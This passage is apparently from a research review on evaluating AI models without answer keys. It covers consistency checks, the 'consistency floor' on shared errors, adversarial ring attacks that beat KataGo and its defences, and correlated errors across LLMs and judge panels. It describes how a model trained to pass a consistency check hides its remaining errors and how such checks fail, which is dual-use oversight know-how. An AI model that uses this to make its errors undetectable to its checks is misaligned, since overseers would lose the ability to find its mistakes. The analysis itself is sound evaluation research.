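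| Checks | Expected failures in the weak subject | Expected failures in the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| First stage, 400 per subject | 4 | 0.4 |
| Second stage, 6,000 in the weak subject | 60 | 0 |
| Both stages | 64 | 0.4 |
| For comparison, 1,000 per subject | 10 | 0.9 |

Testing in two stages finds about six times as many failures as splitting the checks evenly across subjects. The weak subject has only a 2% chance of passing all 400 first-stage checks and going undetected. If the contradictions were spread evenly, both methods would find about 11 failures in 10,000 checks. The tester should estimate the weak subject's violation rate from the second stage alone, because a subject can have the most failures in the first stage partly by luck.

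The tester loses information about the other subjects. By the $3/n$ rule, 400 checks with no violations are consistent with a violation rate as high as 0.75%, which is close to the weak subject's rate.

Once testers know the rates, human reviewers can start where the rates are highest. In the medical assessments that Huang and colleagues studied, one of the five areas produced about two thirds of Gemini 3.1 Pro's mismatches, so a reviewer with little time could have started there. This works only if the tester has sorted the questions by a feature related to where the failures occur. A tester who sorted GPT-5.4's failures by topic would have missed that most of them came from nested negations. A subject with a low rate may also still contain errors that the model makes every time.

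### Errors that leave no contradiction

The invented Model F shows how badly a violation rate can mislead. The older model contradicted itself on 150 pairs and flipped 50, so it made 200 errors, or four for every three contradictions. Model F contradicts itself on only 5 pairs, and a tester who assumed the same ratio would estimate about 7 errors. Model F actually makes 40, because errors fell only fivefold while contradictions fell thirtyfold.

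A model that accepts the false claim of a complement pair either accepts the true claim as well, which is a contradiction, or rejects it, which is a flip. Gorbett and colleagues used this split to work out how much shared error a tester can prove without labels. They call it false agreement when two models both accept the same false claim. Let $A_i$ mean that model $i$ accepts both claims of a pair, and $F_i$ that it flips the pair. Then

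$$\text{false agreement} = P(A_1, A_2) + P(A_1, F_2) + P(F_1, A_2) + P(F_1, F_2).$$

A tester can measure the first term without knowing which claims are true, because two models that both accept a pair of contradictory claims must share an error. Gorbett and colleagues call this term the consistency floor because false agreement cannot be lower than it. In their example of 100 pairs, the models share 10 errors, 6 of which show up as contradictions, so false agreement is 10% and the floor is 6%.

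They also prove that the same answers cannot give a tighter bound. The highest possible rate of false agreement is the share of pairs on which both models accept at least one claim in common. Suppose this happens in 90 of the 100 pairs. Both models accept both claims in 6 of those pairs and agree on only one claim in the other 84. False agreement would be 90% if that one claim were false in all 84 pairs and 6% if it were true in all of them, but the models' answers would be the same either way. To narrow the range, a tester would need labels or an assumption, for example that the two models err independently.

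The share of the error that the floor certifies varies widely in practice. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. They used the models' yes-or-no answers and two kinds of probe, both simple classifiers that classify a claim as true or false from the model's internal activity. One compares that activity with the averages for true and false claims, and the other is a standard logistic regression. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of false agreement that the floor certifies, and the second is the share in which both models flip.

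| What judges the claims | Simple facts | Questions about a passage | Whether one text implies another | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models' answers | 98% / 0% | 74% / 5% | 71% / 4% | 85% / 1% |
| Models' answers, adjusted | 78% / 1% | 33% / 29% | 30% / 27% | 45% / 17% |
| Averages probe, trained on one claim | 81% / 1% | 20% / 50% | 46% / 24% | 32% / 31% |
| Averages probe, trained on both claims | 77% / 1% | 5% / 73% | 21% / 47% | 34% / 26% |
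| Logistic probe, trained on one claim | 98% / 0% | 62% / 12% | 60% / 16% | 59% / 17% |
| Logistic probe, trained on both claims | 48% / 18% | 37% / 25% | 39% / 23% | 37% / 30% |

The encouraging result in the first row partly reflects the models' tendency to say yes. A model that accepts nearly every claim accepts both halves of most pairs, so its errors are easy to catch. For the second row, the researchers raised the threshold for a yes until each model accepted as many claims as its averages probe did. The floor then certified less than half of the false agreement on everything except simple facts.

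The two figures in a cell don't add up to 100% because in the remaining cases one model accepts both claims and the other flips. In those cases, a tester can see that the model that accepts both claims has contradicted itself and can look into the pair, but cannot prove that the model that flips is wrong.

On the three harder collections, between 8% and 37% of what a typical pair of models both accepted was false, according to the adjusted answers. The floor was between 2% and 11%. A tester relying on the floor would have known that the models shared some errors, but could easily have underestimated how many by a factor of several.

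The guarantee also requires that the two claims in a pair can't both be true. "Some birds can fly" and "some birds cannot fly" look like opposites, but both are true, so a model that accepts both is right. Gorbett and colleagues built their pairs from the structure of existing collections. Someone testing a model in use would have to generate new pairs, and any pair with two true claims could lead the check to certify an error the model didn't make.

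### Training a model to pass the check

The table also compares probes trained only on the original claim of each pair with probes trained on both claims, which includes the check in training. Training on both lowered the certified share in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was the averages probe on film reviews, where the certified share rose by two points. On questions about a passage, the averages probe's certified share fell from 20% to 5%, while the share in which both probes flipped rose from 50% to 73%.

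Gorbett and colleagues explain that training on both claims pushes a probe towards consistent answers. A probe that has learned to give the two claims opposite verdicts will tend to get both wrong when it misjudges a pair. The effect can be weaker than it is on questions about a passage. The other probes trained on both claims flipped both verdicts in 1% to 47% of their shared errors. Because these figures are shares of the error, they don't show that training on both claims made the probes less accurate.

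The same could happen to a language model that loses reward whenever it contradicts itself. If it accepts both that 61 is larger than 72 and that 61 is smaller, it can avoid the penalty by withdrawing either claim, true or false. Suppose a model contradicts itself on 100 pairs, and training makes it consistently right on 70 and consistently wrong on 30. Errors fall from 100 to 30, but a consistency check that would have found all 100 before training would find none of the remaining 30.

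A developer may have good reason to train a model to pass a consistency check, but a tester should then stop using that check to estimate how many errors remain. Other checks may still work, because making a model more consistent on one logical relation often doesn't make it more consistent on others. In the 2023 forecasting experiments, asking GPT-4 to answer each question together with its opposite made it more consistent on negation but not on paraphrases or Bayes' rule.

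The same instruction had more mixed results with the older GPT-3.5-turbo. Its strong violations fell from 52.6% to 37.1% on negation and from 68.6% to 51.0% on Bayes' rule, but rose from 30.8% to 41.3% on paraphrases. Fluri and colleagues also told both models to restate each question in a standard form and answer that instead. This didn't help with paraphrases, partly because the models restated different wordings of a question in different ways. GPT-4's strong violations on paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 14.4%.

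Fluri and colleagues treated these instructions as a simple stand-in for training. They had no outcomes to compare the forecasts with, so the experiment can't show whether GPT-4's more consistent answers on negation were also more accurate. It does suggest that a tester should keep some relations out of training and use them only for testing.

### Larger sets of related questions

A flip that stays hidden in one complement pair may still conflict with the answers to other questions, depending on the kind of mistake behind it. Suppose five people, A to E, were born in 1810, 1820, 1830, 1840 and 1850. A tester asks a model who is older in each of the ten possible pairs, then checks the ten possible groups of three for cycles.

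| The model's mistake | Wrong answers | Cycles |
|---|---|---|
| It says that E is older than A and gets the rest right | 1 | 3 |
| It says that D is older than C and gets the rest right | 1 | 0 |
| It puts A's birth in 1860 | 4 | 0 |

The first mistake is easy to expose. The model's answers make A older than B, B older than E, and E older than A, and they form the same kind of cycle with C or D in place of B. All three cycles include the comparison of A and E, and changing that one answer removes them all, so the tester can guess which answer is wrong. Even if the model gets each of the other comparisons right only 90% of the time, independently, at least one of the three cycles appears with a probability of about 99%.

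The second mistake produces no cycle, because C and D are neighbours in the order. Swapping them gives another possible order that fits every comparison among these five people. A model is most likely to make mistakes on close calls, so many real flips may be of this kind.

The third mistake is the worst, and the consistency check misses it too, because all four wrong answers follow from one false belief and so agree with one another. To expose it, the tester has to ask about something the model learned separately. If the model also accepts that A published a book in 1835, that belief conflicts with the wrong birth year. But if the model has worked out the publication date from the wrong birth year and puts the book in 1885, the answers still agree and the mistake stays hidden.

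*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes a general version of this limit. Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probability forecasts could have come from coherent beliefs if and only if no combination of bets against them guarantees a profit. A tester who checks whether any combination of bets guarantees a profit against a model's answers therefore learns everything that the axioms of probability can reveal about those answers. If the model passes, no further coherence check of the same answers can fail.

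A model that passes a consistency check may still have badly wrong beliefs, because, as Andrews stresses, it can satisfy every axiom with arbitrary beliefs. Andrews recommends coherence tests only alongside other ways of evaluating and training models. To find more errors after a model passes, a tester has to ask new questions. Andrews suggests that a second AI model could write them, based on where the first has failed before.

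Larger sets of questions should therefore expose flips that come from isolated slips, unless the slip is between close neighbours. They are much less likely to expose a false belief that the model has reasoned from correctly. No published experiment in this area has measured how often the flips of real language models fall into each group.

### A blind spot in a superhuman Go program

KataGo, a Go program first released in 2019, is a well-documented case of a superhuman program with a severe error that nobody had noticed. It was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). They trained an opponent, called an adversary, against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could consult KataGo's neural network while planning its moves, but could not see the numbers inside it.

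Wang and colleagues' first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. That worked only when KataGo searched very little, and a simple rule about passing stopped it. They then trained a second adversary against KataGo with that rule in place, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 "visits" (a measure of search) per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. With ten million visits per move, which would take over an hour on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games.

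The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, he beat a top-ranked KataGo program online in more than 90% of games, and he also won after giving it a nine-stone head start.

Wang and colleagues did not run the kind of consistency checks used on Leela, so it is unknown whether one would have found the flaw. Checks that rotate the board probably would not have found it, because a ring is equally dangerous in every orientation. KataGo also averages its choice of moves over rotations and reflections by default, which removes differences between them but does not correct an error they share.

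The recommended-move check looks more promising. For most of a losing game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. A drop that sudden would fail the check badly. In some games the estimate also swung wildly before settling on a loss. Until then, however, the estimates before and after each move were wrong but agreed with one another, so the check would have found no problem in most of the game.

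A tester would also have needed positions with rings of this kind, which are rare in ordinary games, including those that KataGo plays against itself in training. Players, including professionals, had used the program for years, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the flaw before. Random sampling from normal games would have needed a great many positions to find such a rare failure. A search for large drops in KataGo's rating of the position, like the one the chess researchers suggested, might have done better, but the drop comes so late that most of the positions before it would do little to guide the search.

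The adversary was trained on the reliable result at the end of each game, and a consistency checker has no equivalent. The rules of Go determine who has won even when no human can judge the individual moves, so the training program could reward whatever worked. A tester can copy this method where a final outcome is available, as with code that either runs or crashes. There is no final score to train an adversary on for a moral judgement or a forecast for 2040.

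### Defending KataGo against known attacks

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved program, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits by forming a slightly different ring.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence again after more training, along with two others. One alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary to find new attacks and training KataGo to resist them. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small areas of the board, with a transformer, the design behind today's language models. They trained new adversaries against each defence.

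| Defence | Games won by a new ring attack | Visits per move by the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, version of December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| Practice positions, version of May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences helped to some extent. After the nine rounds, another adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program, won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits but only 4% when it used 4,096. Every defended program remained vulnerable to some version of the ring attack. Human players see only slight differences between the versions and find them about equally easy to resist, so KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular rings without learning what they have in common.

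Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated flaw in the December 2023 version. A new adversary could get KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier position then kept it from taking a stone back. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, though it worked less well when KataGo searched more. The developer had been adding ring positions to the training for a year by then, but those positions could not have helped against a different kind of flaw.

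In these experiments, it was easy to protect KataGo against any one fixed attack, but the protection did not extend to the next attack, much as GPT-4's gains on negation did not extend to paraphrases. Passing a check for a failure that developers already know about is therefore weak evidence that a model is free of failures they haven't found.

The result for transformers has become more relevant since July 29, 2026, when KataGo released its first official version that supports them. It plans to use them for its training games as well. The announcement describes the new models as stronger and more efficient but gives no results on robustness. Playing them against the adversaries of 2023 and 2024 would not show whether they are robust, because earlier versions of KataGo beat the old adversaries and then lost many games to new ones.

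## Whether a second model can find errors that the first makes consistently

If one model always names Sydney as the capital of Australia and another always names Canberra, at least one of them must be wrong. A tester can see this without an answer key, even though neither model contradicts itself. But the comparison misses any error that both models make.

### Errors that other models do not repeat

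Tan and colleagues checked whether five other models shared Qwen2.5 7B's self-consistent errors. The table gives the proportion of those errors that each model also made consistently.

| Other model | Trivia (4,638 errors) | Science (952 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13.6% | 28.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 14.2% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 20.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.4% | 15.9% |

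Most of the errors therefore seem specific to one model or a few. The true overlap is probably larger, because a model that gave the same wrong answer on 14 of its 15 samples would not count as sharing the error.

The researchers then used a second model to improve their probe, which reads a model's internal activity. They gave the second model the question and the first model's answer, trained another probe on the second model's activity, and took a weighted average of the two probes' scores. The table shows how well the combined score separated Qwen2.5 7B's self-consistent errors from its right answers, measured by AUROC.

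| Second model | Science | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.825 | 0.866 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.836 | 0.871 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.845 | 0.883 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.869 | 0.938 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.879 | 0.951 |

A second model from another family helped slightly more than one of similar size from the same family, but a large second model helped much more than a small one. The benefit may therefore come mostly from the larger models' knowledge. The method also needs labelled examples for training.

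Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, avoid labels by measuring how much the first model's answer surprises the second. If the answer consists of $T$ tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_T$, and the second model gives each token the probability $p_v(y_t)$ after reading the question and the tokens before it, the score is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_v(y_t)\right).$$

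The first model's answer gets a higher score when the second model gives it a lower probability. A one-token answer scores 2 at a probability of 50% and 100 at 1%. In detecting wrong answers to MMLU questions, this score had an average AUROC of 0.73 across 15 pairs of small models, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. When Qwen2.5 7B checked OLMo 3 7B, the AUROC was 0.90, while OLMo's own uncertainty did no better than guessing.

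The method failed when the two models had similar gaps in their knowledge. When Qwen2.5 7B checked Mistral 7B on trivia, the AUROC fell to 0.42, worse than guessing. In every pair, the second model was at least as accurate as the first, so the results don't show whether a weaker model can check a stronger one. Anyone using this method to test the most capable model available would have to rely on a weaker one.

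*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks with long answers. On questions where a model's own samples agreed, other models disagreed with it more when it was wrong than when it was right.

Disagreement between models has exposed at least one such error in practice. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a software project in which the developers didn't notice a wrong translation of some code until they tried a second model to save money and got different behaviour. Different behaviour doesn't prove there is an error, though, because a task may allow several correct programs.

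### Similarity between more capable models

Other researchers have found that models' errors become more alike as the models improve. To measure this, they have to allow for accuracy, since two models that are nearly always right will nearly always agree. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, do so with a measure called CAPA:

$$\text{CAPA} = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

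Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two models agree, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often they would agree if each kept its accuracy but they erred independently and chose among the wrong options at random. CAPA is 0 if these two rates are equal and 1 if the models always agree. The full measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option, but the invented example below assumes that each model picks one of four options.

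| | Weaker pair | Stronger pair |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each model | 50% | 80% |
| Both right | 35% | 72% |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 15% | 8% |
| Observed agreement | 50% | 80% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 33.3% | 65.3% |
| CAPA | 0.25 | 0.42 |

For the stronger pair, chance agreement is $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.653$. The stronger models share fewer errors, but those make up a larger proportion of each model's errors. Each weaker model repeats 15 of the other's 50 errors per 100 questions, or 30%, while each stronger one repeats 8 of 20, or 40%. A rise in CAPA can therefore mean that a second model exposes a smaller share of the remaining errors, even when shared errors have become less common.

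Goel and colleagues calculated CAPA for 130 models on two collections of difficult questions. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy, overall and within individual subject categories. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so the trend doesn't seem to arise just because better models get only hard questions wrong.

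They also found that models judging answers without an answer key favoured models similar to themselves. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as correct, but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. The Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% against Qwen2.5 7B's 41%. The preference for similar models remained after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

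### When both models are wrong

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both err. Among 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they chose among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company. It was also higher between more accurate models, even when they had different developers and designs.

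Random choice is a weak baseline for judging how often two models make the same error, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. A question about the lightest structural metal might offer aluminium, lead, gold and the correct answer, magnesium. Two models that both err would probably choose aluminium even if they had nothing else in common. A tester looking for disagreement would still miss the error, whatever the reason for the shared choice.

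*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) comes closest to testing whether models from different companies share consistent errors. Ding compared the most common answers of GPT-4.1 and three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions.

| Claude model | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Expected from each model's preferred letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
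| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

Both models usually repeated these shared errors across samples, so asking either one again would seldom have exposed them. The numbers are small, and the result for Opus could be due to chance. Some of the answer keys may also be wrong.

The highest figure, an average correlation of 0.77 between two models' errors, comes from forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Spiro defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The correlation barely changed when Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

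This correlation exaggerates how much the models have in common, because every model's error contains the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters choose probabilities independently of each other and of events, with a variance of $\sigma^2$. If $o$ is the outcome, the correlation between their errors is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(o)}{\operatorname{Var}(o) + \sigma^2}.$$

If half the events happen, $\operatorname{Var}(o)$ is 0.25. If the forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, $\sigma^2$ is 0.04 and the correlation between the forecasters' errors is 0.86, even though their forecasts are independent. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a common error.

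### Why the estimates differ

Much of the gap between Tan and colleagues' 5% to 29% and Kim and colleagues' 60% comes from what they counted. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) separates two quantities. Joint failure is how often both models are wrong when at least one is. Error agreement is how often their answers match when both are wrong. If at least one model errs on 100 questions, both err on 40, and their wrong answers match on 60% of those 40, then the models give the same wrong answer to 24 questions and different answers to the other 76.

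The 60% that Kim and colleagues reported is error agreement, which counts only questions that both models got wrong. Tan and colleagues started from all of one model's consistent errors, including those on which the other model was right. In Ding's results, GPT-4.1 was wrong on about half of such questions (some 24 of the 46). Opus 4.7 therefore gave the same wrong answer in roughly a quarter of GPT-4.1's errors, even though the two matched in half the cases where both were wrong.

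The answer format also affects how often models give the same wrong answer. Two models that misjudge a true-or-false claim always do so, while an open question such as "Who wrote this book?" has many possible wrong answers. Tan and colleagues used open questions, and Kim and colleagues used multiple choice. However, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that removing the options can also make it more common for all models to fail on the same question. In multiple-choice form, each of 130 graduate-level science questions was answered correctly by at least one of the 52 models tested. Without the options, every model failed on the same 10 of 79 questions from that collection, though not necessarily with the same answer.

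Model strength explains less of the overlap in errors. Kim and colleagues found more agreement between more accurate models, and Qwen2.5 14B and 72B repeated more of the 7B model's errors than the 3B model did. But Llama 3.1 70B repeated fewer than Llama 3.2 3B. In Ding's newer and much smaller comparison, Opus 4.7 had the lowest error agreement of the three Claude models. In all these studies, models shared more errors than chance predicts, but none gives a reliable figure for the strongest models of late 2026.

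### What a different model family adds

An obvious remedy is to choose a second model from another family. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with their 15 open-weight models, which come from five families. They measured false agreement, in which two models' probes accept the same false claim. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of false claims that each accepts, and $\rho$ is their error correlation (how far they err on the same claims beyond chance), then

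$$\text{false agreement} = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The overlap between two models' errors is the overlap that independent errors would produce plus the extra overlap from correlation. With the averages probe, choosing the second model from a different family lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With logistic probes, correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

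The invented pairs below show why the benefit is so small.

| Second model | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $\rho$ | Independent overlap | Extra overlap | False agreement | First model's errors exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 20% | 20% | 0.36 | 4.0% | 5.8% | 9.8% | 51% |
| Another family | 20% | 20% | 0.26 | 4.0% | 4.2% | 8.2% | 59% |
| Another family, slightly less accurate | 20% | 23% | 0.26 | 4.6% | 4.4% | 9.0% | 55% |
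| Same family, much more accurate | 20% | 10% | 0.36 | 2.0% | 4.3% | 6.3% | 68% |

Choosing a second model from a different family reduces only the extra overlap, and a small loss of accuracy cancels half of the gain. Halving the second model's error rate helps more, even when both models come from the same family. In the real comparison, two families contained only one model each, and these models were less accurate than average. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, the independent overlap was almost the same within and across families, and the extra overlap fell by about one percentage point with the averages probe and 0.3 points with the logistic probe.

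False agreement varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%. On average, the second probe exposed only about two fifths of the more accurate one's errors. A tester would therefore do better to measure how often two models err together on questions with known answers than to rely on the fact that different companies made them.

### Panels of judges

A tester can also add more models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences. They had to say whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two judges' errors was $\bar\phi = 0.391$. Kohli used a standard statistical formula to work out how many independent votes $k$ correlated judges are worth:

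$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18.$$

As $k$ grows, the result approaches $1/\bar\phi$, so even an unlimited number of judges with the same average correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that nine judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94% if they had erred independently. On two other collections of sentences, the best judge beat the panel.

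The panel was more useful for flagging possible errors than for supplying answers. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, well above the overall figure. But they were unanimous and wrong on about 29 of the 1,000 pairs. On another 22, all nine were wrong but gave different answers, so their disagreement would have alerted a tester. Some of these errors are debatable, because the answer key was the majority view of 100 people and Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed.

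Chen proves that comparing models two at a time cannot determine how often a whole panel fails. In the invented example below, two groups of three models each answer four questions.

| Question | Wrong in the first group | Wrong in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | None |
| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |

In both groups, every model errs on two questions and every pair of models errs together on one, so the error correlations are zero. But only the first group has a question that every model gets wrong.

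Chen uses $\beta$ for the share of questions that every model gets wrong. Any system that picks one of the models' answers, by voting or otherwise, can be right on at most $1-\beta$ of the questions. On a set of 330 maths problems, all 67 models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed on the same 17, so no such system could score above 94.8%. On difficult programming problems, 18 models all failed on the same 5 of 63. These counts are small, and automatic marking can reject correct answers.

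This ceiling limits how many errors a panel can correct, but a panel can also expose errors that it can't correct. If 67 models give several different wrong answers to a problem, a tester can see that most of those answers are wrong but can't get the right one by choosing among them.

### Which errors remain hidden

A second model is most likely to expose a consistent error that comes from something peculiar to the first, such as a fact it learned wrongly or two concepts it confuses. The model that answered "new moon" instead of "full moon" may have made this kind of error. A second model is more likely to repeat the false claim that aluminium is the lightest structural metal, because it appears on web pages that many developers could have used for training. If both models give that answer every time, comparing their answers won't reveal the error.

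Disagreement also becomes less informative when the second model is much weaker. Suppose the first model errs on 50 of 1,000 questions and the second on 200. They give the same wrong answer to 20 questions and different wrong answers to 10. The models then disagree on 200 questions, but the first is wrong on only 30 of those. A reviewer would have to examine 170 right answers to find these 30 errors, and would miss the other 20, which are among the 800 questions on which the models agree. A reviewer who cannot judge the answers would learn where errors may be but not which model made them.

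Gorbett and colleagues tried to find the hidden errors by training a detector on the models' internal activity. Among claims that both averages probes accepted, the detector separated false claims from true ones with an AUROC of 0.82 on familiar collections, but only 0.64 on new ones. Using one model's activity worked as well as using both. A more accurate probe of either model therefore seems more useful than comparing the two for finding errors they share.
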